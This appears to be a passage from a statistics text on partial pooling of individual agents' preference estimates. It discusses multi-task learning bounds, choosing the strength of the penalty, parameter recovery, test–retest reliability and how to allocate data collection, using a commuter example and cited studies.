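The analyst can't find τ² by subtraction when some of the separate estimates are infinite, but can quickly check whether commuters differ by using the counts of train mornings, which are always finite. If every commuter had a train probability of 72%, the number of train mornings out of ten would have a variance of 10 × 0.72 × 0.28, or 2.0. In the earlier population with m = 1 and τ² = 0.25, the variance is 2.9. With 100 commuters, that excess is about three standard errors, so the analyst would probably notice it. With 20 commuters, it is only 1.3 standard errors, and chance could easily hide it.

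The analyst estimates τ² by fitting the two-level model, then refits the model to resampled data sets to see how uncertain the estimate is. Each resample should draw whole commuters, not single mornings, because one commuter's mornings all reflect the same weight. If the plausible values of τ² run from 0 to 0.5, the share b for a ten-morning record could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. When τ² is this uncertain, full Bayes is safer than empirical Bayes.

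### Comparing with both extremes

A partially pooled model needs two baselines. If it beats separate estimation, other agents' data helped. If it also beats complete pooling, accounting for differences between agents helped too. Separate estimation usually needs a small penalty to keep the estimates finite.

Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, show why both baselines are useful. Their data are phone-sensor readings from 30 volunteers, not preferences, but the model is the same logistic one with a set of weights for each person. It had to tell sitting from five other activities, using 101 weights and 225 to 328 training observations per volunteer. These are the average error rates on new observations over 100 random splits:

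| What the volunteers share | No individual departures | Individual departures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 3.48% | 1.12% |
| A few groups | 2.15% | 0.84% |
| A few components | 1.30% | 0.80% |

Fitting each volunteer separately gave an error rate of 1.95%, which was lower than the rate with grouping. An analyst who compared grouping only with complete pooling would have missed this and thought that grouping helped. Letting each volunteer depart from the shared structure reduced the errors in every row, and it mattered more than the choice of structure.

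### A pull with a limit

The right-hand column comes from a method that Duan and Wang designed for agents whose similarity is unknown. In its simplest version, it looks for a centre β and individual weights wᵢ that minimise

the sum over agents of (loss of wᵢ on agent i's data + λ × ‖wᵢ − β‖)

Gleave and Habryka's penalty used the squared distance, which pulls harder on agents further from the centre. This one uses the distance itself, so it pulls equally hard at any distance. With one weight and normal errors, it moves each separate estimate towards the centre by at most a fixed amount, and any estimate within that amount of the centre moves all the way there. Suppose the limit and the centre are both 1. Bea's estimate then goes from 0.85 to 1, Ada's from 2.20 to 1.20 and Carl's from −1.39 to −0.39. This resembles the cap that Efron and Morris proposed, extended to many weights. The method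 also limits each agent's influence on the centre, so a few very unusual agents can't shift it far.

The main theorem assumes that all but a fraction ε of the agents have weights within a distance δ of some common point. The rest can be anywhere. For N agents with n observations each, the average squared error is then, up to constants and logarithms, at most

d/(Nn) + min(δ², d/n) + ε d/n

- The first term is the error of complete pooling when all agents are identical.
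- The second grows as the agents differ more, but never exceeds the error of separate estimation.
- The third is the cost of not knowing which agents are the unusual ones.

The analyst doesn't need to know δ or ε, and the unusual agents' errors stay within a constant factor of the standard bound for separate estimation. Duan and Wang also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

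The theorem's conditions exclude many of the records for which pooling is most attractive. Each agent needs more than a constant times d × log n × log N observations. The theorem does not specify the constant, but for the phone data d × log n × log N is about 2,000, far more observations than any volunteer supplied. The good results on the phone data are so far evidence for the method, but they do not confirm the theorem. The theorem also requires ε to be small and every agent's data to be informative in every direction. It covers logistic models if the weights are bounded and the features vary enough.

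The theorem's constants also make it a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. In the simplest case, estimating one average per agent, the theorem's penalty for 100 agents allows each estimate to move by about 22 standard errors, which would completely pool almost any real population. Duan and Wang instead set λ to c√(d/n) and choose c by testing predictions on held-out data. They also point out that δ can't be estimated from the data accurately enough to calculate the bound, so an analyst can't use the bound to show that pooling worked in a particular case.

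*Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (Kim, 2026) relaxes the requirement that each agent's data cover every direction. If the d features are spread evenly over a sphere, the earlier guarantee weakens by a factor of at least d², or 100 for ten features. Kim's penalty measures how much an agent's weights and the centre differ in their predictions for the situations that agent faced. The resulting error rate matches the earlier one when agents' data cover broadly similar directions, and otherwise stays within logarithmic factors of the rate for estimating each agent separately.

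This guarantee covers prediction error in situations like those on record, not error in the weights. If a commuter has always paid the same fare, neither the loss nor Kim's penalty determines her separate weights for minutes and dollars. To predict her response to a new fare, the analyst would have to fill in the missing information from the centre, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Choosing the strength and testing the result

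Duan and Wang choose c by five-fold cross-validation. They split every agent's record into five parts, fit the model to four parts of everyone's data, predict the fifth, and repeat until every part has been predicted. Because all agents share one c, even short records together provide enough predictions to choose it. Choices from the same session or about the same prompt should stay in the same part, because near-copies in both the fitted and held-out data would favour a model that memorises.

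In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how much the strength of the penalty can matter. They modelled how 631 active users of an image generator chose between pairs of images, and held out 50 pairs per user for testing. Accuracy on those pairs peaked at 77.3% with a mild penalty and fell to 74.7% when the penalty was about 30 times stronger. Anyone who picks a penalty by comparing results like these should report its accuracy on further pairs, since the best of several results on the same test data is partly luck.

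For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, a single set of weights reached 69.3% and the partially pooled model reached 77.1%. This gain of nearly eight points is much larger than the usual gain for language-model answers, perhaps because tastes in images differ more or because these features capture the differences better. A version without the joint model of users reached 76.4%, but it still pulled each user towards a common set of weights, so it doesn't test estimating each user separately.

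All 631 users helped to train the model, so these results don't show how well it would work for somebody new. To test this, the analyst trains the shared parts of the model without some of the agents, then predicts those agents' remaining choices after seeing, say, the first zero, two, five and ten from each. Results for new and original agents can differ. In Tran and colleagues' simulations, adding more agents hardly changed the accuracy for the original agents but clearly improved it for new ones.

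The measure of success matters too. Suppose a commuter has w = 1. Estimates of 0.1 and 3 both predict that she will take the train every morning, which is right 73% of the time. But log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what she actually did, is 0.67 for the low estimate and 0.86 for the high one, compared with 0.58 for her true weight and 0.69 for a coin flip.

In the population with m = 1 and τ² = 0.25, accuracy would show no benefit from partial pooling. With ten mornings of data per commuter, partial pooling gives a negative weight only to someone who took the bus every time, so partial and complete pooling both predict the train for practically everyone. Partial pooling does lower the log loss, but only by about 0.008 per choice. The analyst would need one held-out choice from each of roughly 1,000 commuters for that gain to reach two standard errors.

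### Finding the agents who lose

Most agents have too few held-out choices to be scored reliably on their own, so it makes more sense to score groups of agents for whom pooling might work badly. The analyst can group agents by known characteristics, by record length, or by how far their training data put them from the mean, and then compare predicted with actual choices in each group.

In the earlier example with a 10% minority, the fitted weights for the minority averaged −0.18, while the true mean was −1. The model would predict that they take the train on about 46% of mornings, but they take it on 28%. Ten held-out mornings from each of ten members would be enough to detect this gap, since it would be more than three standard errors. The same check can compare methods. If separate estimation predicts a group's held-out choices better than partial pooling does, then partial pooling is pulling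 that group's estimates too strongly or toward the wrong mean.

### Simulating agents with known preferences

Held-out choices can show that a model predicts well, but not that its weights are right, because nobody knows a real agent's true weights. Parameter recovery tests whether the model can estimate weights accurately by using simulated agents, whose weights are known. The analyst picks plausible weights, uses them to simulate the same number of choices in the same situations as in the real data, fits the model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the original weights.

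Bai and colleagues simulated five users who judged images by weighting five scores, such as colourfulness and how well an image matched its prompt. After 100 noise-free comparisons, the fitted models correctly predicted 89% to 91% of new comparisons. Yet for one user, whose true weights were 0.24, 0.11, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.22, the fitted weights averaged 0.17, 0, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.44. The second score got no weight, and the last got twice its true weight. Some of the scores measure similar things, which makes their weights hard to estimate separately.

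Researchers often summarise recovery by the correlation between true and estimated weights, which can hide the effect of pooling. If every commuter has ten mornings of data, shrinkage moves each estimate the same fraction of the way towards the mean, at least in the approximate formula. The correlation is then 0.57 under both separate estimation and partial pooling, even though partial pooling cuts the squared error to a third. Analysts should therefore also report the size of the errors.

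Simulated agents also tend to match the model's assumptions. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, followed the usual procedure of generating data from the best-fitting model and then refitting it to those data. This can show that the records are too short or that two weights are hard to separate, but it can't show that the model describes people correctly. A harder test would add a minority with different tastes, some careless agents, and circumstances that depend on taste, and then check how badly the method fails.

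Pike and colleagues gave 548 people five decision tasks, fitted hierarchical models to their choices, and retested 115 of them two weeks later. Almost every parameter was recovered well (the lowest correlation was about 0.46), and estimates from the two sessions mostly agreed well. But parameters that should measure the same trait in different tasks, such as learning rates, were generally unrelated. Good recovery also doesn't guarantee stability. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, parameters were recovered well in simulation, but most had a reliability below 0.5 when people repeated the task.

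### Can pooling inflate reliability?

Test–retest reliability measures how well estimates from two sessions agree, usually on a scale where 1 is perfect. It can depend heavily on how researchers fit the model. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* tested a task in which the better of two options occasionally changes, and found the highest reliability when partial pooling combined data across both people and sessions. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, report that learning-rate reliability in that study ranged from 0.16 to 0.59, depending on the estimation method.

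*Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* gives a similar comparison for 50 people who chose repeatedly among four options. These are the reliabilities of their tendency to repeat a choice:

| Previous outcome | Simple averages for each session | Joint hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Loss | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Neither | 0.66 | 0.71 |

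One objection to such comparisons is that pooling can make estimates agree without making them more accurate. With ten mornings per session, for example, shrinkage towards the population mean reduces the gap between a commuter's two estimates to a third of its size, and complete pooling would remove it. Correlations are less vulnerable, because shrinking everyone's estimates by the same share leaves the correlation at 0.33, the same as under separate estimation.

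Pooling across sessions can inflate the correlation too. Suppose the analyst moves each session's estimate halfway towards that commuter's average over both sessions. The correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.78, because each estimate now contains some of the other session's data. Even if all commuters were identical and their estimates differed only because of noise, the correlation would be 0.6.

A joint model can avoid this mistake by directly estimating how strongly people's underlying parameters correlate between sessions, after allowing for noise in each session. This correlation is a reasonable measure of how stable a trait is, but it will usually be higher than the reliability of an estimate from a single session. Pike and colleagues calculated reliability both from separate fits to each session and from a joint model, so readers can see the difference. A more direct test of pooling is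 to fit the first session alone and predict the choices in the second.

### More agents or more choices from each?

An analyst who is still collecting data can decide how to divide the effort. Suppose the budget allows 1,000 recorded mornings in the population with m = 1 and τ² = 0.25. The variance of the estimated population mean is about (τ² + v)/N for N commuters, and the error formulas derived earlier give the other two columns:

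| Design | Variance of the estimated mean | Squared error per commuter, separate estimation | Squared error per commuter, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 commuters, 100 mornings each | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.042 |
| 100 commuters, 10 mornings each | 0.0076 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 500 commuters, 2 mornings each | 0.0056 | 2.5 | 0.23 |

Spreading the same number of mornings over more commuters improves the estimate of the population mean but worsens the estimate for each commuter. With two mornings per commuter, partial pooling is only slightly more accurate than assigning everyone the population mean, which gives an error of 0.25.

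The approximation is poor when each commuter makes only two choices. A commuter with w = 1 makes the same choice twice 61% of the time, and then has no finite separate estimate, so the figure of 2.5 has little meaning. The calculation of 0.0056 also treats τ² as known. If both m and τ² must be estimated from the same choices, a more exact calculation gives a variance of about 0.0085 for 500 commuters and 0.0082 for 100, so the larger sample loses its advantage. The standard error of the τ² estimate would also be about 0.26 for 500 commuters, which is more than τ² itself, compared with 0.12 for 100.

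Recruiting people also costs money. If recruiting a new commuter costs as much as recording five mornings, the cheapest way to estimate the mean is to record about ten mornings from each commuter. A study that needs accurate estimates for individuals should record more mornings from each. If the results will be used for new agents with short records, the study should spend more of its budget on recruiting varied agents.

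### Choosing what to ask

Choices are most informative near indifference, so better questions can save more data than a better division of the budget. For a commuter with w = 3, a surcharge that lowers the train's reward by 3 makes each choice about 5.5 times as informative. For a commuter with w = 1, the best surcharge adds only 27%. The analyst must know how much the surcharge lowers the commuter's reward and roughly where the commuter's indifference point lies. Pooled data can supply a first guess at that point, which the analyst can then refine using the commuter's own answers.

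Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, apply this idea to language models. Generating answers is cheap and human labels are expensive, so they propose generating many answers to each prompt and paying people to compare only the most informative pairs. They prove upper and lower bounds showing that, for models trained with direct preference optimisation, the choice of pairs affects the final result through a single information matrix, which measures how precisely the chosen comparisons determine the parameters that matter for the model's performance. In tests on simulated data and two language-model data sets, this method gave better results than common selection rules with the same number of labels.

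Their method assumes that everyone shares one reward function. When people disagree, the choice of pairs can also change the pooled ranking, as with the Pew survey questions. The most informative pairs for a shared reward may also be poor for learning how people differ, because that requires questions that people with different tastes would answer differently.
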